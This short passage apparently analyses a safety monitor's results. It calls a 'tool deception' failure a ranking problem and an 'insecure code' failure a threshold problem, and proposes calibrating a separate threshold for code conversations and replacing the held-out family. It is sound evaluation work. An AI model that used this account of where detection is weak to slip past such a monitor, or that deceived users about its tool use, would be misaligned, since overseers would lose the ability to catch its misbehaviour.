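Tool deception is mainly a ranking failure, so a new threshold would not help much. Insecure code is an operating-point failure, because nearly all conversations about code score below the shared threshold. Since the company can tell which conversations contain code, it could collect at least 299 harmless ones and calibrate a separate threshold for them. Because this change would be based on the held-out results, insecure code would become a development family, and the next version would need a new held-out family to replace it.
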